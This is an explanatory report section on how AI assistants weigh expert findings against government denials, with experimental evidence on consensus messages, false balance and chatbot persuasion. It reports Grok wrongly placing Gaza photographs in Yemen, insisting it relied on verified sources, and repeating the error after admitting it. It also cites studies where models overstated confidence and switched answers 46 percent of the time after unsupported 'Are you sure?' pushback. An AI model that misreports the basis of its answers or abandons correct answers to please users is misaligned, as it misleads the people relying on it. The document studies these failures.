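A chatbot that trusts official American sources would also have trouble with Gaza, because it would have to choose between the US-funded FEWS NET, which shared in the famine finding, and the acting US ambassador, who questioned it.

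### Grok and the photographs from Gaza

Assistants also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how they weigh sources. In early August 2025, people on X asked Grok about a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old girl, in her mother's arms. Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP had taken it in Gaza City on 2 August, but Grok said it showed a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018.

When users objected, Grok replied that it relied on verified sources. It eventually admitted the mistake, but the next day it gave the wrong answer again. It had already wrongly said that another of al-Qattaa's photographs, of a starving child in Gaza, was taken in Yemen in 2016. Some people took Grok's answers as proof that the pictures were fake. They accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, of spreading disinformation for posting the first picture, and the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation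 for publishing the second.

Grok apparently matched the picture of Mariam to a similar one from another famine. It wasn't choosing between the IPC and Israel's denial of the famine, or between any two accounts of the photograph. Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, also placed the picture in Yemen, although Mistral had a deal to use AFP's articles. Finding the original photograph and reading its caption would have prevented the mistake, but a better rule about which sources to trust would not have.

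Each kind of error needs a different remedy:

| What went wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant got a fact wrong | Grok moved a photograph from Gaza to Yemen | Finding the original |
| It used old information | It says in December 2026 that Gaza is in famine | Checking for a newer report |
| It counted copies as evidence | It believes a claim because ten sites repeat it | Tracing the claim to its origin |
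| It gave a source too much weight | It believes the CDC's autism page because of the agency's name | Checking what the studies found |
| It gave the claims equal weight | It calls the 15 percent threshold "disputed" | Looking it up in the 2021 manual |

A tester who sees only a wrong answer often can't tell whether the assistant failed to find the facts or weighed them badly. The tester can check by supplying the correct facts and asking again. If Grok had been given al-Qattaa's caption and then answered with the right date, its problem would have been finding the facts. If it had still called the date disputed, the problem would have been how it weighed them.

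Many errors in the same direction can also reveal a bias. Suppose an assistant makes ten mistakes about a conflict and all ten favour the same government. If each mistake were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of all ten favouring that government would be about 1 in 1,000. The two photographs of suffering in Gaza were both wrongly attributed to Yemen, but two errors are far too few to show a bias, especially when the same kind of confusion could explain both.

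People who deny a finding can use an error even if it was innocent. Grok's answers didn't affect the IPC's tables, which don't rely on photographs, but they gave people a reason to dismiss what they had seen.

### Confidence grades and users who keep insisting

The NPR and *BMJ Open* tests weren't designed to measure how assistants weigh a finding by the IPC, WHO or the IPCC against a government's denial. They also scored answers to single questions, but people who disbelieve a finding often argue. Older research gives some idea of what could go wrong, although its models are long out of date.

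In 2023 Romain Lacombe and colleagues took statements from recent IPCC reports, removed the confidence grades, and asked language models to supply them. The best result was 47 percent correct, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among the four grades. The models also tended to overstate confidence in statements the IPCC had graded low or medium. A model can therefore report an expert body's finding correctly but misstate how confident the body was. For the Gaza finding, that would mean reporting the famine but leaving out the word "reasonable".

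In the same year, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models a range of classification tasks, then challenged their answers with remarks that contained no evidence, such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time, and on average they became less accurate.

This seems to conflict with Caulfield's experience that a second answer is usually better. But Caulfield asks the chatbot to go back to the sources, which can turn up new evidence, while "Are you sure?" only expresses the user's doubt. The models are also three years apart, and Caulfield was describing chatbots that can search the web.

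A test of current assistants would need two kinds of user. One would keep repeating that there was no famine in Gaza, and the assistant should hold to its answer. The other would point out that a second phone survey found extreme hunger in only 12 percent of households, and the assistant should become less confident. Without the second user, a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.

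## What do these choices do to users' trust and accuracy?

NPR's testers marked a chatbot down if its correction came late, assuming that many people would have stopped reading by then. That is plausible, but they scored the answers and didn't ask anyone what they believed after reading one. To learn how an answer affects people, researchers have to give different people different versions and compare the readers afterwards.

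Experiments have used newspaper articles, statements about scientific agreement and conversations with chatbots. But they measured different things, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

### Four outcomes

An answer about a disputed finding can affect:

- accuracy, meaning how close the user's beliefs are to the truth
- trust in the assistant
- trust in the expert body
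- calibration, meaning whether the user's trust in a source matches how reliable it is

An assistant can improve either users' trust or their accuracy while making the other worse. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It hedges on 30 of its answers, which include 15 of its 20 mistakes. A user who believes every answer has 20 false beliefs. A user who believes only the 70 unhedged answers has five, but misses 15 true ones. The second user trusts the assistant less, but has fewer false beliefs and is better calibrated.

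Many experiments instead measure how much people think experts agree. Someone can correctly say that 97 percent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming without accepting it themselves.

### News articles that quote both sides

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims against, one presented only the claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

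One remedy, which Dunwoody recommended, is to quote both sides but say where most experts stand. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works when readers get an exact count of the experts.

In his first three experiments, about 800 Americans estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Everyone saw how many critics liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about each film. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. This group distinguished less clearly between mediocre films and those that critics agreed were good.

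Psychologists often report such a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.5, the average person in one group scores higher than about 69 percent of the other group, compared with about 54 percent if *d* is 0.1. Koehler's three experiments gave values of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The 0.59 came from the experiment in which people had to rate the excerpts before estimating a score. But the excerpts made the estimates themselves significantly less accurate in only one of the three experiments.

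Koehler's fourth experiment is closer to a dispute over a finding. He showed 393 people a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On one statement about carbon taxes, 93 percent of the panel agreed and 2 percent disagreed. When people also read one comment from each side, they saw less agreement among the economists on the high-consensus statements and were less willing to base government policy on the panel's view. The comments made little difference on statements that divided the panel.

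The effect was small (a partial eta squared of 0.028, or about 3 percent of the variation not explained by other factors). It is still surprising, because the correct percentages were on the same screen.

Koehler also varied the order of the comments. People were more willing to base policy on the panel's view when the expert who agreed with the statement came first (3.25 on a five-point scale, versus 2.87). This somewhat supports opening an answer with the finding, but order made no difference to how much agreement people perceived, so the effect on policy views may be due to chance.

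Stating the consensus clearly does seem to help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which such a statement reduced the weight readers gave people who denied the consensus. So an assistant that quotes a denial should also say how strong the evidence is, but shouldn't expect one sentence to cancel the denial's effect completely.

These researchers mostly chose topics where one side was clearly right or where they had counted how many experts took each side, so less certain readers were less accurate. With a famine finding, a less certain reader can be more accurate. If the right probability is 0.73, as in the earlier invented example, an answer that lowers a reader's estimate from 0.95 to 0.75 makes it more accurate.

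### Telling people that scientists agree

Researchers have also tested messages about the scientific consensus without an opposing claim. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), 10,527 people read either a neutral message or one saying that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. A third group also read that 88 percent of scientists consider it a crisis.

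| Outcome of the 97 percent message | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The largest effect is the least impressive, because people who have just read "97 percent" can repeat it without changing their beliefs about the climate. Belief that people are the main cause of climate change shifted much less, and support for public action hardly changed. Adding the figure about a crisis made no further difference to belief, worry or support.

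*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines and found almost the same pattern. A single message about the scientific consensus had an effect size of 0.55 on how much agreement people perceived among scientists and 0.12 on their own beliefs.

Defenders of these messages reply that one sentence costs almost nothing and can reach millions of people. The 27-country sample also left little room for improvement. Participants came from social media, 68 percent had a university degree, and on average they already thought about 85 percent of climate scientists agreed. People on the political right and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more, mainly because they started further from the truth.

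That last result favours the consensus position, because critics had worried that announcing a consensus would annoy sceptics and harden their views. Rode (2022) checked for this in a meta-analysis of experiments on climate attitudes and found little evidence that consensus messages backfire, though some people may well be annoyed by them.

These effects fade, however. *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, a study that surveyed Americans twice, found that 40 percent of the original effect remained after 26 days. At that rate, a ten-point rise in someone's estimate would shrink to about four points. The effect lasted best among people who were doubtful or dismissive about climate change.

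Researchers also disagree about whether the messages lead people to support action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) argues that they do, in steps: people learn that scientists agree, their own beliefs and worries shift slightly, and these shifts make them more supportive. Experiments can show the first step directly because researchers randomly choose who sees the message. The later steps are harder to establish because researchers don't randomly assign people's beliefs and worries.

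### Vaccines, and a consensus that someone contradicts

The evidence on vaccines is mixed and more limited. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, people who read about the medical consensus believed less strongly than a control group that vaccines are linked to autism (average scores of 2.15 and 3.07). The control group had only 43 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by around ten percentage points, but did not find that this increased support for vaccination.

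A user who asks about a famine has often already heard the denial. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* tested the closest parallel by showing some people the climate consensus together with a real petition claiming that there was none. The petition largely cancelled the effect of the consensus message. When researchers warned people beforehand about attempts to mislead them, up to two-thirds of the effect survived. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested popular messages on 13,000 Americans. A consensus message combined with a warning about fake debates also got the best results there, although none of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

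An assistant should be careful about warning users to expect misleading claims from a government, because the warning covers good objections as well as bad ones. If it had given that warning about Israel in September 2025, users might have dismissed the fair complaint about the second hunger survey along with the false one about the 15 percent threshold. It can safely warn users about a specific claim that it has checked.

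These messages can also affect trust in experts. *Learning from and about scientists*, an experiment with 2,545 people, found that hearing about the consensus among climate scientists changed how credible they seemed, especially how skilled. This change accounted for up to about 40 percent of the message's effect on belief. But more trust in experts isn't always an improvement. In March 2020, it would have made people more likely to accept WHO's mistaken claim that COVID-19 was not airborne.

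### Chatbots that argue with conspiracy theories

Conversations with chatbots have changed beliefs much more than one-line messages have. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The 2,190 believers then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model tried to refute some participants' theories, using what they had written, and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest.

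In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21 percent among people whose theory the model had challenged and by 1 percent in the control group. After the conversation, 27 percent of the people whose theory was challenged no longer thought it more likely than not, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Belief was still about as low two months later. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI and public institutions more, but people with minimal trust in AI also changed their minds somewhat.

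It wasn't clear from this what had persuaded them. It could have been the evidence, the politeness, the length of the replies, or an idea that machines are impartial. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, therefore ran two new experiments with 2,193 people and removed one feature at a time. Several of their versions resemble the styles of answer an assistant might use:

| What they changed | Did it still work about as well? |
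|---|---|
| The model informed people without trying to persuade them | Yes |
| It wrote replies about half as long | Yes |
| It sent a single message tailored to the person | Yes |
| It told people in advance that it would try to change their minds | Yes |
| It called the theory false but gave no facts or arguments | No, the effect was much smaller |

The last version is closest to the bare "yes" about Gaza City, a verdict without reasons. The match isn't exact, because the model still used other means to persuade people. But the result is a good reason to include evidence, such as who measured what, even in a short answer.

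The other rows don't show that the versions were equally good. Most groups had around 130 people, enough to detect a version that was only half as effective, but a smaller drop in effectiveness could have gone unnoticed. Costello and colleagues also didn't test a both-sides answer. In every version, the model told people that their theory was false or gave them reasons to think so.

The experiment also measured whether people believed a conspiracy theory less, which is an improvement in accuracy only if the theory is false. A chatbot that is good at lowering belief could lower belief in something true. The experiment gives little reason to expect that people would resist if a government used a model in the same way to argue that there had been no famine.

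### Parents and the HPV vaccine

A chatbot also needs to do better than the alternatives. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and Britain whose children hadn't been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, or who weren't sure whether their children had been. Some parents spent at least three minutes with a chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination and given their main reason for not vaccinating. Others spent at least three minutes reading their country's public health material, and a control group received nothing.

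The parents then rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year. Compared with the control group, the effects were:

| Group | Straight away (*d*) | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Public health material | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot in its usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect |
| Chatbot limited to three sentences per message | 0.33 | No clear effect |

None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the control group, but 45 days is a short time to arrange one, so that result doesn't mean much yet. The study may also slightly overstate the chatbots' effect, because more parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, and those who dropped out were slightly more hesitant to begin with.

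Chatbots have done better in other trials. Sehgal and colleagues describe one in which a chatbot outperformed a CDC brochure, though parents spent far longer with the chatbot. In another, Chinese parents who could use a chatbot at any time for two weeks were much more likely to book or get the vaccine than parents without one.

The trial's results are less encouraging than those on conspiracy theories, but the trial measured the intention to vaccinate a child, which depends on cost, time and the family doctor as well as on beliefs. The trial also compared conversation with a leaflet. If a well-written page from a health agency works as well as a conversation, an assistant could help many users by finding that page and quoting it accurately, provided the agency still publishes what its experts think.

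### When users think the assistant is biased

These choices only help if people trust the assistant enough to listen. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models about 30 political topics, such as school vouchers and the death penalty, and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the topics, people thought nearly all the models leaned left (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Democrats saw this lean too, though less strongly than Republicans.

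The researchers then told the models to be neutral. The new answers gave both sides' arguments and used words like "complex" and "balance". People found them less biased and better, and said they were more likely to trust and use such a model.

The study is a good argument for the both-sides position on the death penalty, but a weaker one on factual questions. Its topics are mainly about values, and it measured what people thought of the answers rather than whether they learned anything true. An assistant that called the 15 percent threshold "complex" might gain trust while misinforming people. Hall told Harrison that an assistant that simply states facts might seem biased too, and that he and his colleagues planned to test this.

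*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when someone else calls the assistant biased. Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

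Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning and by 0.86 points with it, a 28 percent smaller drop. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34 percent without the warning and 22 percent with it. The warning also slightly lowered general trust in AI (*d* = −0.10). People who had seen it wrote more and argued more, so they apparently hadn't just disengaged.

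The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive to people in both parties, although ChatGPT had the same instructions whether or not they had seen it. A government that can't refute a finding might therefore do better to attack the assistants that report it. Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, but the questions were about economics, and participants may not have felt strongly about them. A warning might reduce persuasion more when the question is about a war.

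### Hedged and direct answers

An assistant that reports the Gaza finding has to convey that the evidence for it is of a weaker grade, so it matters whether hedged answers help people judge what to believe. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right.

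In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people usually overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

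Both studies support hedging when the assistant has a reason for it, but neither supports hedging every answer, which would not help users decide which ones to check. The result on length also suggests that users might believe a claim-by-claim answer just because it is long.

However, these hedges expressed the model's own uncertainty, while the word "reasonable" in the Gaza finding expresses the IPC's. A user might take the word as praise for the evidence, so an assistant should explain what it means.

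### Why polls can't settle this

Surveys can show whether people who use chatbots hold different beliefs from people who don't, but they can't show on their own whether chatbots caused the difference. KFF, the American health policy organisation behind KFF Health News, polls people about both asking AI for health advice and false claims about vaccines. Even if chatbot users believed more of these claims, they might have believed them before they used a chatbot.

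But the same pattern could appear even if chatbots changed nobody's mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who distrust doctors, suppose 60 percent ask chatbots about health and 40 percent believe that vaccines cause autism, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among another 1,000 who trust doctors, 20 percent ask chatbots and 10 percent believe the claim.

Of the 800 chatbot users, 260 (33 percent) believe the false claim, compared with 240 of the 1,200 others (20 percent). The users are more often wrong because distrust of doctors makes people more likely both to use chatbots and to believe the claim.

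Chatbots could even be helping. If they had persuaded a quarter of those 260 people to drop the claim, 24 percent of users would still believe it, a higher share than among everyone else. People who already fear vaccines also have more reason to ask chatbots about them, so the belief may come before the chatbot use. A pollster can adjust for trust in doctors, age or education, but only if the survey asked about them. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help show which came first, and an experiment that randomly assigned chatbot use would be better still.

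Polls can measure how many people ask chatbots about vaccines and how much they trust the answers, which helps us judge how far an error could spread.

### What carries over to a government's denial

The result about evidence probably carries over best, because it held across many different conspiracy theories and doesn't seem specific to them. "The IPC's 2021 manual already had this threshold" will probably persuade more people than "the IPC is right", though how many more is a guess. Unlike most participants in those experiments, people who trust the government that issued the denial have an added reason to resist the evidence.

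The research on false balance should also apply where the evidence is one-sided, as it is on the threshold or on MMR and autism. In the Northwestern experiments, the opposing view had its effect regardless of who expressed it. It is a further assumption that a foreign ministry would have the same effect as a climate sceptic. A ministry has more authority with some readers than with others, so the effect might vary a great deal by country.

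Consensus messages apply less well to the Gaza finding, because an assistant can't honestly give a figure like 97 percent for it. *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation* points out that even on climate change, there is much less causal evidence about the effects of denying a consensus than about the effects of communicating one.

Any claim that a style of answer would raise or lower trust in the IPC is mostly extrapolation. The closest evidence is the study of climate scientists' credibility, but a user who hears that the IPC inferred the death rate might trust it less because of the gap in the data, or more because it admitted the gap.

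### The experiment that would fill the gap

A better experiment would use disputes whose outcome is now known, with the names changed so that participants couldn't rely on memory. Researchers could include the glacier date, India's pandemic deaths and the claim that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. Each participant would see ten disputes. Four groups would get answers, each in one of the styles compared earlier: both sides, a bare verdict, the finding with the denial attributed, or claim by claim. A fifth group would see only a description of each dispute. The first four groups would get the same facts, except where a style is defined by leaving facts out.

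The set must include cases where the expert body was wrong. Suppose both-sides answers leave people at 50 percent on every finding and bare verdicts leave them at 95 percent. Claim-by-claim answers leave them at 90 percent when the body was right and 40 percent when it was wrong. With the squared-error score used earlier, where lower is better, the results would be:

| Style | All ten findings right | Two of the ten wrong |
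|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bare verdict | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Claim by claim | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If every finding in the test were right, the bare verdict would win, and researchers would conclude that assistants should never mention doubts. With two wrong findings, the claim-by-claim answer does far better. (It may not in reality. These are invented numbers, and readers might find the long answers confusing.)

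The researchers should also vary the denial. Some denials would give no reasons, some would contain a correct objection, and some would contain a mistaken one. The denying government could be the participant's own, an ally or a rival, but the wording would stay the same.

They would then measure each outcome separately:

- For accuracy, participants would give the probability that the finding is true, before and after reading.
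- For trust in the assistant, they would choose whether to use it for another question or look elsewhere.
- For trust in the expert body, they would say how far they would believe its next finding.
- For calibration, researchers would check whether participants relied more on the assistant and the body in the cases where each was right.

A month later, participants would see the government's statement again and answer the same questions. Many people will keep hearing a denial long after they close the chatbot, and judging by the climate petition, this could undo much of what they learned.

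Such an experiment would have to be large. If each person gives one answer, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups requires about 1,570 people per group. Consensus messages change beliefs by roughly that much. With five groups, the experiment would need nearly 8,000 people. If only 40 percent of the effect remained a month later, detecting it would take about 9,800 people per group. Asking each person about ten disputes would reduce these numbers, but by less than a factor of ten, because one person's answers tend to be similar.
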